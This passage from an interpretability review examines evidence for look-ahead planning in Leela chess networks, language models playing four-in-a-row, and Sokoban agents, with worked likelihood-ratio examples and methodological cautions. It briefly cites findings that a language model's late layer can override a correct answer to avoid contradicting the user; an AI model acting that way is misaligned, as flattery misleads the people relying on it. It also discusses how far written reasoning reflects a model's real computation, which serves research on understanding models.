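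### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues read a choice of move from each of Leela's layers by adapting a technique called the logit lens. For each layer, they zeroed out what the later layers add to the activations and passed the result to the output stage. They kept the rescaling steps between layers because the output stage works with rescaled activations.

This method involves no extra training. Training a decoder to predict Leela's final move from its earlier layers would have penalised the disagreements the researchers wanted to find.

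They call a puzzle "forgotten" if an earlier layer solves it but the final output does not. Leela must also give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves have been played, so it can finish these combinations even though it doesn't start them. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, which remove puzzles that a much weaker network can solve, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

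In one forgotten puzzle, Leela can force checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen capture on f1. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 13 comes just before the layer that produces the final output.

| Reading taken after | Queen takes on f1 (correct) | Queen to c8 (Leela's choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
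| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Every move except the capture loses. Leela has a second output that estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and it gives a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and at most 0.3% after any other move.

The example also shows why a correct answer in an earlier layer is not enough to establish look-ahead. The network already ranks the capture first after layer 0, but at that layer it tends to favour captures of any kind, and this one happens to be correct. The jump at layer 12 is more interesting because that layer contains the attention head that carries information back from the third move to the first. A puzzle counts as forgotten if any one of more than a dozen readings is correct, so some of the 8,648 probably qualify by chance.

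### Does look-ahead still work in these positions?

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. This is possible because Leela still gives the correct move some probability, which an intervention can lower.

The results for the forgotten puzzles were similar to those for solved puzzles, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's destination square lowered the log odds of the correct move more than 95% of patches to random squares did. By this standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 testable puzzles, whereas chance would produce about 5%. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so these puzzles may simply be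 harder to decode.

Look-ahead could be present without being the reason an earlier layer found the solution. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move was still the favourite at layer 13. They cut the layer 12 head's link from the third move to the first. The correct move stopped being the favourite in 29.9% of cases. Cutting the head's strongest other link did this in only 5.8%.

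Also cutting the corresponding link in a head in layer 13 raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the control. These are lower bounds, since the same information can reach the first move's square by other routes, but more than half of the solutions survived both cuts. So for a large minority of these 2,068 puzzles, there is good evidence that Leela works out the answer by looking ahead and then discards it. For the rest, this is plausible but unproven.

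### Why does Leela discard the solution?

Many of the discarded moves are sacrifices. In an unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. The share was 87.3% among the 8,648 filtered puzzles, but the filters favour sacrifices. In 68.3% of those puzzles, Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move.

The change often happens very late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final layer's feed-forward step could have displaced it.

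To test whether the late layers favour safety, Sandmann and colleagues used scores from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose hand-written rules rate things like king safety and threats. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

preference = Σ π_ℓ(m) · Δc(m),

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move changes the score for concept c. Suppose a layer gives 75% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 25% to one that worsens it by 40. Its preference for king safety is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 40 = 5.

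In 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, Leela's early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers put more weight on protecting Leela's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then steered Leela against this caution. They calculated the direction in activation space that most increases the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and changed the activations at layer 13 to

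h′ = h − 0.5 · n · v,

where v is that direction, with length one, and n is the average length of the activations at that layer. They chose the layer, concept and strength on the set of 10,000 puzzles, where steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. It gained 519 puzzles and lost 129. Applied to the forgotten puzzles, without the 53 that were in both sets, the same setting recovered 71.7%. Random directions helped far less.

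This is strong evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that steering uncovers solutions Leela had already worked out, because with the same setting Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Steering seems to make Leela play more boldly in general, and the right move in a puzzle is usually bold. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

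Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety concepts were just labels for such moves. Concepts more closely tied to these moves did tend to work better for steering, but the concept for the opponent's threats worked much better than its tie to them would predict. A more direct control would use positions where a tempting sacrifice fails. If steering lets the network play a solution that its look-ahead has already found, it should make sound sacrifices much more likely and unsound ones only slightly more likely.

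Leela's final answers to the forgotten puzzles are wrong even by the standard of its training, which taught it to imitate tree searches, not to solve puzzles. When the researchers ran the search used in training on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Positions like these were probably too rare for training to correct Leela's answers.

The last layer usually helps. If Leela's move were read from layer 13 instead, it would fail 23.3% of the puzzles it normally solves and play about 600 Elo points weaker in complete games. When the full chess engine searches up to 800 positions, it also plays the right move in 97.8% of the forgotten puzzles.

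Before the correct move in these positions, Leela's second output gives an average winning chance of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. After the move, the average rises to 75.6%. The 21.6% figure may itself result from what happens in the last layer, but neither output indicates that the position is won, so it would be too strong to say that Leela "knows" it is winning.

Other Leela networks also have forgotten puzzles, though the researchers ran the interventions on only one network. They cite similar findings in language models, where a late layer can override a correct answer when the prompt contains false examples or when the answer would contradict the user.

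### What would a behavioural test have concluded?

Leela's failures on the 8,648 puzzles often come from what its last layer does with the result of its look-ahead. A test that scored only its chosen moves would have given it zero on all of them, and the tester would naturally conclude that Leela cannot look three moves ahead in such positions. Since about a quarter of the puzzles are mates in two, the tester might even decide that it cannot see a mate in two. Someone trying to improve the network might then add layers to deepen its look-ahead, even where look-ahead is not the problem.

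This also affects measuring look-ahead depth from Leela's solve rates. If deeper puzzles contain more sacrifices, Leela will fail more of them even if it looks equally far ahead in every puzzle. The comparison suggested earlier, between three-, five- and seven-move puzzles, would also need to match the puzzles for sacrifices.

A finer behavioural test might have found a hint of the hidden solution. For 86.3% of the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues found a small change to the board that substantially lowered the probability Leela gave to the correct move but hardly affected a much weaker network. Leela's output therefore responds to details that matter to the combination, even when it plays a different move. But the researchers chose these changes because they had this effect, and a sophisticated pattern detector could respond to the same details. The researchers needed internal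 tests to connect the response to the third move.

### Search trees in written reasoning

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models that reason in writing before choosing a move. The models played four-in-a-row on the same 4-by-9 board that van Opheusden and colleagues had used with people. The game is much less common online than chess, so the models are less likely to rely on memorised positions.

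The tournament had 27 entrants, and each pair played four games. Some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the researchers analysed the 14 entrants whose full reasoning was available, which gave them 9,696 reasoning traces. Another language model, GPT-5, turned each trace into a tree. The first level contains the moves the player considered, the second contains the opponent's possible replies, and so on.

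GPT-5 converted the traces into trees fairly accurately. For 140 traces that a person also converted by hand, its tree had the same maximum depth as the person's 98.6% of the time and was identical 75.0% of the time. It did not systematically miss deep moves.

These trees come from what the models wrote, not from their activations, so they are not mechanistic evidence. The disagreement here is between a model's written reasoning, which looks like search, and its choice. The question is whether the model uses that reasoning when it chooses.

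### Three ways to choose from the same tree

Chen and colleagues compared rules for choosing a move from a tree. All the rules use the same estimate h(s) of how good a position s is for the player, a weighted sum of features like those in van Opheusden and colleagues' model of human play.

The full-tree rule starts at the ends of the tree and works back. If a position has no continuation in the tree, its value is V(s) = h(s). Otherwise,

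V(s) = max V(s′) on the player's turn, and V(s) = min V(s′) on the opponent's,

where s′ runs over the positions that follow s in the tree. The rule assumes that each side picks what is best for itself.

The myopic rule scores each candidate first move using only the position s immediately after it, so V(s) = h(s).

The discounted rule lies between them. For a position with continuations, it uses

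V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γV*(s),

where V*(s) is the maximum or minimum of the values that follow, depending on whose turn it is. If γ is 1, this is the full-tree rule, and if γ is 0, it is the myopic rule. Each rule then chooses candidate i with probability

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ),

so better moves are more likely but not certain.

Suppose a trace considers two moves. Move A makes a promising row, and the position after it scores 3. The trace lists two replies to A. One leads to a score of 1, and the other blocks the row, creates a threat and leads to a score of −2. Move B is less promising and scores 1, and the only reply listed leads to a score of 0.

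| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree (γ = 1) | −2 | 0 | 12% |
| Discounted, γ = 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Discounted, γ = 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 73% |
| Myopic (γ = 0) | 3 | 1 | 88% |

The preference switches at γ = 0.5. A player that usually chooses A in such positions does so even though it has already written down the reply that spoils the move.

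### Which rule predicts the models' moves?

The researchers fitted each rule to the choices of 13 entrants, leaving out one that had produced too few usable trees. The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13. On turns where only one rule predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. When the researchers fitted γ to the data, it was close to zero for every entrant. In people, by contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues' tree-search model had predicted moves better than a myopic model.

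All the tree-based rules still did better than one that ignored the tree and scored every legal move. So it helps to know which first moves a model considered, though knowing what it wrote about the moves after them doesn't seem to help.

Chen and colleagues tested whether their fitting procedure favoured the myopic rule by generating artificial choices from each rule and checking whether the procedure identified the rule behind them. It identified both rules correctly for 12 of the 13 entrants. They also replaced their features, which came from research on people, with simple counts of each side's pieces in every line of four squares. The myopic rule again fitted better than the full-tree rule for every entrant.

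With these simpler features, though, γ was no longer near zero for three of them. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at its high reasoning setting, 0.44 for the same model at medium, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. The researchers describe these values as small, but a γ of 0.44 gives nearly half the weight to what follows the first move. In the example above, it would leave A only slightly ahead of B. The finding that models completely ignore deeper moves therefore depends partly on the choice of features, at least for these entrants.

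The full-tree rule may also be at a disadvantage when the trace explores some moves more deeply than others. Suppose two moves are equally good, and each scores 1 before the opponent replies and 0 after the best reply. If the trace includes the best reply to only one of them, the full-tree rule values that move at 0 and the other at 1, so it will tend to predict the move that the model examined less. A model that spends longer on its preferred move would then look myopic even if it used what it found. The researchers' main feature set adjusts for whose turn it is, which may correct part of this bias. A fairer test would compare only moves that the trace follows to the same depth.

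### More effort helped, but greater depth did not

Entrants that wrote out larger trees won more games. The cleanest comparison is between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at its high and medium reasoning settings, which use the same weights. The model produced larger trees and won more often at the high setting. The entrants therefore showed one behavioural sign of planning, better results with more computation.

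When Chen and colleagues used look-ahead depth and breadth (the number of first moves considered) together to predict win rates, only breadth was a significant predictor. The average maximum depth was 1.78 plies, where a ply is one move by one player, and it ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 across entrants. The regression had at most 14 data points, and entrants that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, so it is decent evidence that breadth matters but poor evidence that depth has no effect.

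Extra effort could help even without deep look-ahead. A player that considers more first moves is less likely to overlook the square where it has to block. Fits of the myopic rule support this explanation, because entrants that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games. Comparing several first moves is still a form of search, but it looks only one move ahead.

Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead by fitting a model to their choices. The figure for language models comes from the text they write and leaves out anything they didn't write down, so comparing the two numbers can't establish how much further people look ahead. It is more informative that different rules best predict the choices of people and language models, though the researchers had to infer the tree for people too.

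### What happens when parts of the reasoning disappear?

Fitting rules to a model's choices cannot show what causes those choices, so Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three language models. They removed selected paragraphs, gave the shortened text back to the model as its own reasoning, and had it choose again without further reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by the candidate move it discussed and how far ahead the discussion went. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the three models.

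| What the researchers removed | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Only the final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| The final decision and everything about the most discussed rejected move | 0.0–1.2% |
| As in the second row, but keeping paragraphs that mention only the first move | 2.5–4.5% |
| As in the fourth row, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's reply | 2.1–3.7% |

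The written reasoning clearly affects the choice of move, since removing the discussion of the chosen move often changes that choice. Restoring the paragraphs about the first move removes nearly all of this effect. Restoring the paragraphs about the opponent's reply makes almost no further difference.

However, this argument has a gap. A paragraph that mentions only the first move may contain a verdict on it, such as "this looks strong", that the model reached by considering later moves. Keeping that paragraph preserves the result of the look-ahead after the look-ahead itself is removed, so the model may make the same move even if it first chose that move by looking ahead.

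The experiment, which deleted the deeper lines of play from a model's written reasoning, shows that the model doesn't need to reread them when it chooses a move. They may still have influenced the model when it first wrote them. Changing a line would be a better test than deleting it. Researchers could insert a reply that wins for the opponent, remove everything the model wrote afterwards, and let it continue reasoning. If it still chose the losing move, its look-ahead would not be guiding its choice.

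### Does written reasoning show all the computation?

The same experiment suggests that it doesn't. After losing everything about their chosen move, the three models still chose it again in about 40% to 68% of cases. They still had the board and the rest of their reasoning, which was evidently often enough to find the move again.

In every forward pass, a language model also performs computations that it may not write down. Its activations could contain information about later moves, as Leela's do, but Chen and colleagues did not examine them. Their results support the claim that written look-ahead contributes little to these choices, but they don't show whether the models look ahead internally.

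Some internal evidence comes from tic-tac-toe, a simpler game. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to reason in writing and then choose a move. After training, the models chose the best move between 27% and 76% of the time, compared with at most 8% for untrained models that had to answer in the same format. But the features that became prominent inside the best model mainly reflected how far the game had progressed, which is easy to read off the board. Features for whether a player had to block or could force a win remained much less prominent.

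This fits the idea that a model can improve at a game, and write out its reasoning, without relying much on look-ahead. The evidence is modest, because the measure captures which information dominates the activations, and a model could also use information that doesn't dominate them. Nagar and Tan also found that, as in Leela, the models contained information that their choices didn't reflect. Probes could perfectly separate impossible boards from legal ones, yet the models played ordinary moves on both.

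Chen and colleagues studied only one game and only models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may make better use of what they write. The researchers suggest that ignoring deep lines may even be sensible, because those lines are unreliable when a model loses track of the board after a few moves. The existing traces could help test this. If models give more weight to deeper moves in traces that describe the later positions correctly, their short-sightedness would be at least partly a response to their own errors.

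## How much does agreement between the two kinds of evidence prove?

A behavioural sign of planning adds little to the case for planning if the internal evidence already made that behaviour likely. Suppose researchers read a plan from a network's activations and see it grow more accurate as the network processes the same board several times. They then find that the network solves more levels when given extra time. The results agree, but most people would have expected the second after seeing the first, including many who doubted that the network was planning.

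Likelihood ratios make this more precise. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Let H be the hypothesis that the network uses a plan to choose its actions, I the internal finding and S the behavioural signature. Then

odds of H after both results = prior odds × P(I | H) / P(I | not H) × P(S | H, I) / P(S | not H, I),

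where the vertical bar means "given". The last ratio takes the internal finding as given, so it counts only what the signature adds. Treating the two results as independent would count whatever they have in common twice.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before seeing any evidence, a researcher puts the odds that a network plans at 1 to 4, or 20%. The researcher then learns that a plan can be read from inside the network, and that editing this plan changes the network's moves. The researcher judges this finding eight times as likely if the network plans as if it doesn't, so the odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67%. The table shows how three behavioural results would change these odds.

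| Behavioural result | Chance if it plans | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of planning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from thinking time, independent of the internal finding | 90% | 30% | 3 | 86% |
| Gain from thinking time, already likely given the internal finding | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 71% |
| Need for thinking time that begins at a route length calculated in advance | 60% | 12% | 5 | 91% |

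The first two rows describe the same experiment with the same outcome. In the second, the researcher has realised that a network whose memory merely needs time to settle could also play better as its plan-like representation improves with time, so the agreement raises the probability by only four percentage points.

The prediction about route length is riskier. Even if the network plans, the researcher may have misjudged how fast its routes grow, so the threshold has only a 60% chance of appearing where expected. But few other mechanisms would produce a threshold there, so finding one would be stronger evidence of planning. If the prediction failed, the probability of planning would fall from 67% to 48%.

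The 12% in the last row is a weighted average over two rival explanations. Suppose a network that doesn't plan has an 80% chance of using heuristics, which would produce the threshold 5% of the time, and a 20% chance of passing information from square to square without forming a plan, as in dead-end filling, which would produce it 40% of the time. The average is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.12. A signature can be much weaker evidence when a plausible rival would also often produce it. If the two rivals were equally likely, the average would be 22.5%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 5 to 2.7, and the final probability would be 84%.

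The order of the results doesn't change the total. In the second row, the two results are together worth 8 × 1.2 = 9.6. If the gain from thinking time had come first and been worth 3, the internal finding would have added a factor of only 3.2. That order is closer to the history of the DRC. Guez and colleagues reported the gain in 2019, and Bush and colleagues later looked inside a DRC to find out whether planning or complex heuristics produced such behaviour. The correlation they found across training checkpoints, like the faster improvement of plans during pacing, probably adds only a modest factor.

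### Disabling the plan

A more demanding test would be to disable the plan and check whether the behavioural sign disappears while simpler skills survive. In the DRC, researchers could disable the path channels, then measure the gain from thinking steps again and test the network on levels that need little foresight, such as one where every box starts next to its target. If the gain vanished but the network still solved the easy levels, that would be strong evidence that the gain depends on the plan. If the network could no longer solve either kind of level, the researchers might just have broken it.

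An intervention that removes a network's plan can also remove its other abilities. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the DRC's hidden state, the part of its memory that contains the plan, with average values, the network solved no levels. It would also have lost its gain from thinking time, along with everything else it could do.

The nearest existing result comes from the channel-resetting experiment, in which erasing the memory of all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Resetting 37 path channels cut it by 41.3%, while resetting 37 non-path channels cut it by 10.5%. The margins of error are at most 2.8 points, so chance does not explain this difference.

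The researchers measured only the solve rate on medium levels. They did not report whether, after the reset, the network still gained from thinking steps, still paced or replanned, or could still solve easy levels. The network could also still plan from scratch within a single step after the reset.

With all its path channels reset, the DRC solved at most about a third of the medium levels. The ResNet, which has no memory, solves 59.4% of them. Much of the drop therefore comes from the DRC having learned to depend on its memory, rather than from the levels requiring it.

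The researchers also sorted the channels by hand, and their notes include the effects of ablating at least two of them, so the sorting was not entirely independent of the outcome. This is a small concern, and it probably didn't favour their conclusion, because they put one of these two channels, which they describe as very important, in the non-path group.

If researchers extended this experiment to thinking time by resetting every channel at every step, the gain from extra thinking time would disappear under any explanation, because nothing would carry over between steps. Comparing the effect of resetting path channels with that of resetting other channels would be more informative. Ideally, the two resets would lower the solve rate equally, because a network that fails more levels has more room to improve.

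The experiment would also need many levels. Six thinking steps normally change the outcome of about 9% of medium levels, for a net gain of about 4.6 percentage points. If the reset networks changed their results about as often, a comparison of their gains on 1,000 levels would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points, which is small enough to detect the gain vanishing but not halving. With 5,000 levels, the margin would be about 1.2 points, which is small enough to detect a halving too.

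### Does internal state help to predict what an agent will do?

If researchers can read an agent's plan, they should be better at predicting its actions. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested this with four Sokoban agents. Two of them, MuZero and Thinker, plan with an explicit model of the game. The third was a DRC, and the fourth was IMPALA, a convolutional network without memory that the researchers classed as non-planning. For each agent, they trained another network to predict the next five actions from the current board and action, with or without the agent's internal state. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

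With 50,000 training examples, access to MuZero's plans raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. Access to internal activations gave only a moderate improvement for both the DRC, the suspected planner, and IMPALA, the intended non-planner. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans, or may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. Since the improvement appeared in both networks, it is almost no evidence for or against planning.

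The comparison may understate how useful the DRC's plan is. IMPALA may not be a clean control, because Bush and colleagues found a readable plan in a ResNet, which also has no memory. The agents had trained for only 25 million steps, a tenth as long as Bush and colleagues' DRC. The predictor also had to find any plan among all the DRC's hidden activations. Now that researchers have identified the path channels, they could give a predictor only those channels and compare it with one given the same number of other channels.

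Chung and colleagues also coloured a random empty square blue and trained predictors to estimate whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Adding the internal states of the DRC and IMPALA did not improve the predictions. The researchers suggest that these agents ignored the colour because it didn't affect their reward. But the predictor's input included the board with the blue square, so an easily decoded plan should still have improved its predictions. The DRC's activations may have contained a plan in a form that this predictor failed to learn to decode.

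For the DRC and IMPALA, predictions were much better when the researchers ran each agent in a learned model of the game for five steps and gave the predictor the result. This method beat even predictions based on the explicit planners' plans, and it requires no understanding of how the agent chooses its moves. When the researchers made the learned models less accurate, however, the plan-based action predictions generally lost less accuracy. Reading a plan may therefore be most useful when nobody can simulate an agent's surroundings well, although so far this evidence comes only from agents designed to plan.

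### Why the evidence can look stronger than it is

Researchers often choose puzzles based on how a network performs on them. Jenner and colleagues kept only chess puzzles that Leela solved, so its success on them is certain whether or not it plans, and is no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of exactly 1). The medium Sokoban levels are ones that a DRC without lasting memory had failed, so we should expect memory to matter more on them than on ordinary levels.

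Bush and colleagues tested their steering on 200 levels of each type, but these were 25 original designs, each in eight rotated or reflected versions. If the network treats the versions of a design alike, the 80.6% success rate for rerouting boxes has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points, compared with roughly 5 for 200 unrelated levels. The 2.4-point spread they report reflects differences between five trained probes, not between levels. Steering with random vectors rarely worked, so the effect is still clear, but its size on other levels is much less certain.

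A probe can succeed by picking up information that merely correlates with a plan. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe on a version of BERT, a language model, with randomised weights. The probe still predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Even random weights pass on some information about their input, and a probe can learn to use it.

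The same could happen in Sokoban. A DRC with random weights would still mix information from neighbouring squares, so a probe could decode information about the surrounding board from one square's activations. Such a network would be a harder baseline to beat than the raw contents of a single square.

Taufeeque and colleagues worked in the other direction, predicting each channel's activations from the board. For box-movement channels, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 21% when they used only the present contents of each square, and 66% when they added the future moves. But the correlation also rose from 16% to 40% for the channels they could not interpret. A correlation with future moves is therefore weak evidence that a channel contains the plan, and the results from altering the channels matter more.

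A large probe might work out the route itself. To test this, Arghal and colleagues decoded their language model's next ten actions with probes of one, two and four layers. A larger probe should be better at planning a route, but the four-layer probe did not consistently beat the two-layer one. This is some evidence that the probes were not planning the route themselves, though the four-layer probe may have overfitted because there were only 3,000 training examples.

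Their comparison with random guessing was also lenient. If the agent always moved towards the goal on an open grid, a probe that knew only which two directions led there, and picked between them at random, would get five moves right about 3% of the time. That is well above the rate for random guessing, but less than half of their best probe's 7.3%.

Finally, researchers may write their predictions after they know the results. A known result can still be good evidence, but the researchers may have adjusted the hypothesis to fit it, or tried many tests and reported only those that worked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a demonstration of the second problem. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found places in its brain where activity seemed to respond to the photographs. They had tested many places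 without correcting for the number of tests.

Researchers can make the same mistake with behavioural signatures. In another invented example, each of eight signatures has a 50% chance of appearing in a network that plans and a 10% chance in one that doesn't, independently of the others. Finding a signature chosen in advance multiplies the odds that the network plans by 5. If researchers try all eight and report only that at least one appeared, that report multiplies the odds by only about 1.7, because at least one will almost certainly appear if the network plans, but there is also a 57% chance of this if it doesn't.

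The work on path channels includes both kinds of evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues used their account of the mechanism to predict that the network's choice of route would depend more on how soon it could complete the route than on the route's length. On their level with two preset routes, the network chose the longer route when both were equally close to completion, and the shorter route when that one was closer. Few rival explanations would predict the first choice, though the researchers tested it on only one level. They also made the network solve larger levels by strengthening some of its weights, but this is less convincing as a prediction because they tried several sets of weights. Strengthening only the path channels' kernels, as their account might suggest, worked less well than strengthening all the weights that update and maintain the hidden state.

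### What a convincing study would fix in advance

Psychologists responded to similar problems partly by publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Planning researchers could do much the same. Before their AI agents began studying a Sokoban network, Du and Chung divided Bush and colleagues' findings into 11 criteria. One of the original paper's authors then scored six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the automated scores on 64 of 66 judgements. This tested whether AI agents could recover a published account, which the models may have seen in training, so the results are not independent evidence that the account is right. But the scoring method would also work for new experiments.

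Before measuring any behaviour, researchers conducting a joint study should settle:

- which rival explanations they take seriously, and what each predicts about the signature;
- which levels they will use, including some that the network fails, and how many of these are genuinely different;
- which channels or features count as the plan, preferably by applying a fixed rule to a newly trained network (the automatic rule that Taufeeque and colleagues tried matched their hand labels with an F1 of 73.7%);
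- which controls they will use, such as a network with random weights for the probes, and other channels that lower the solve rate equally for the ablation;
- how large an effect they expect, and what result would count against planning.
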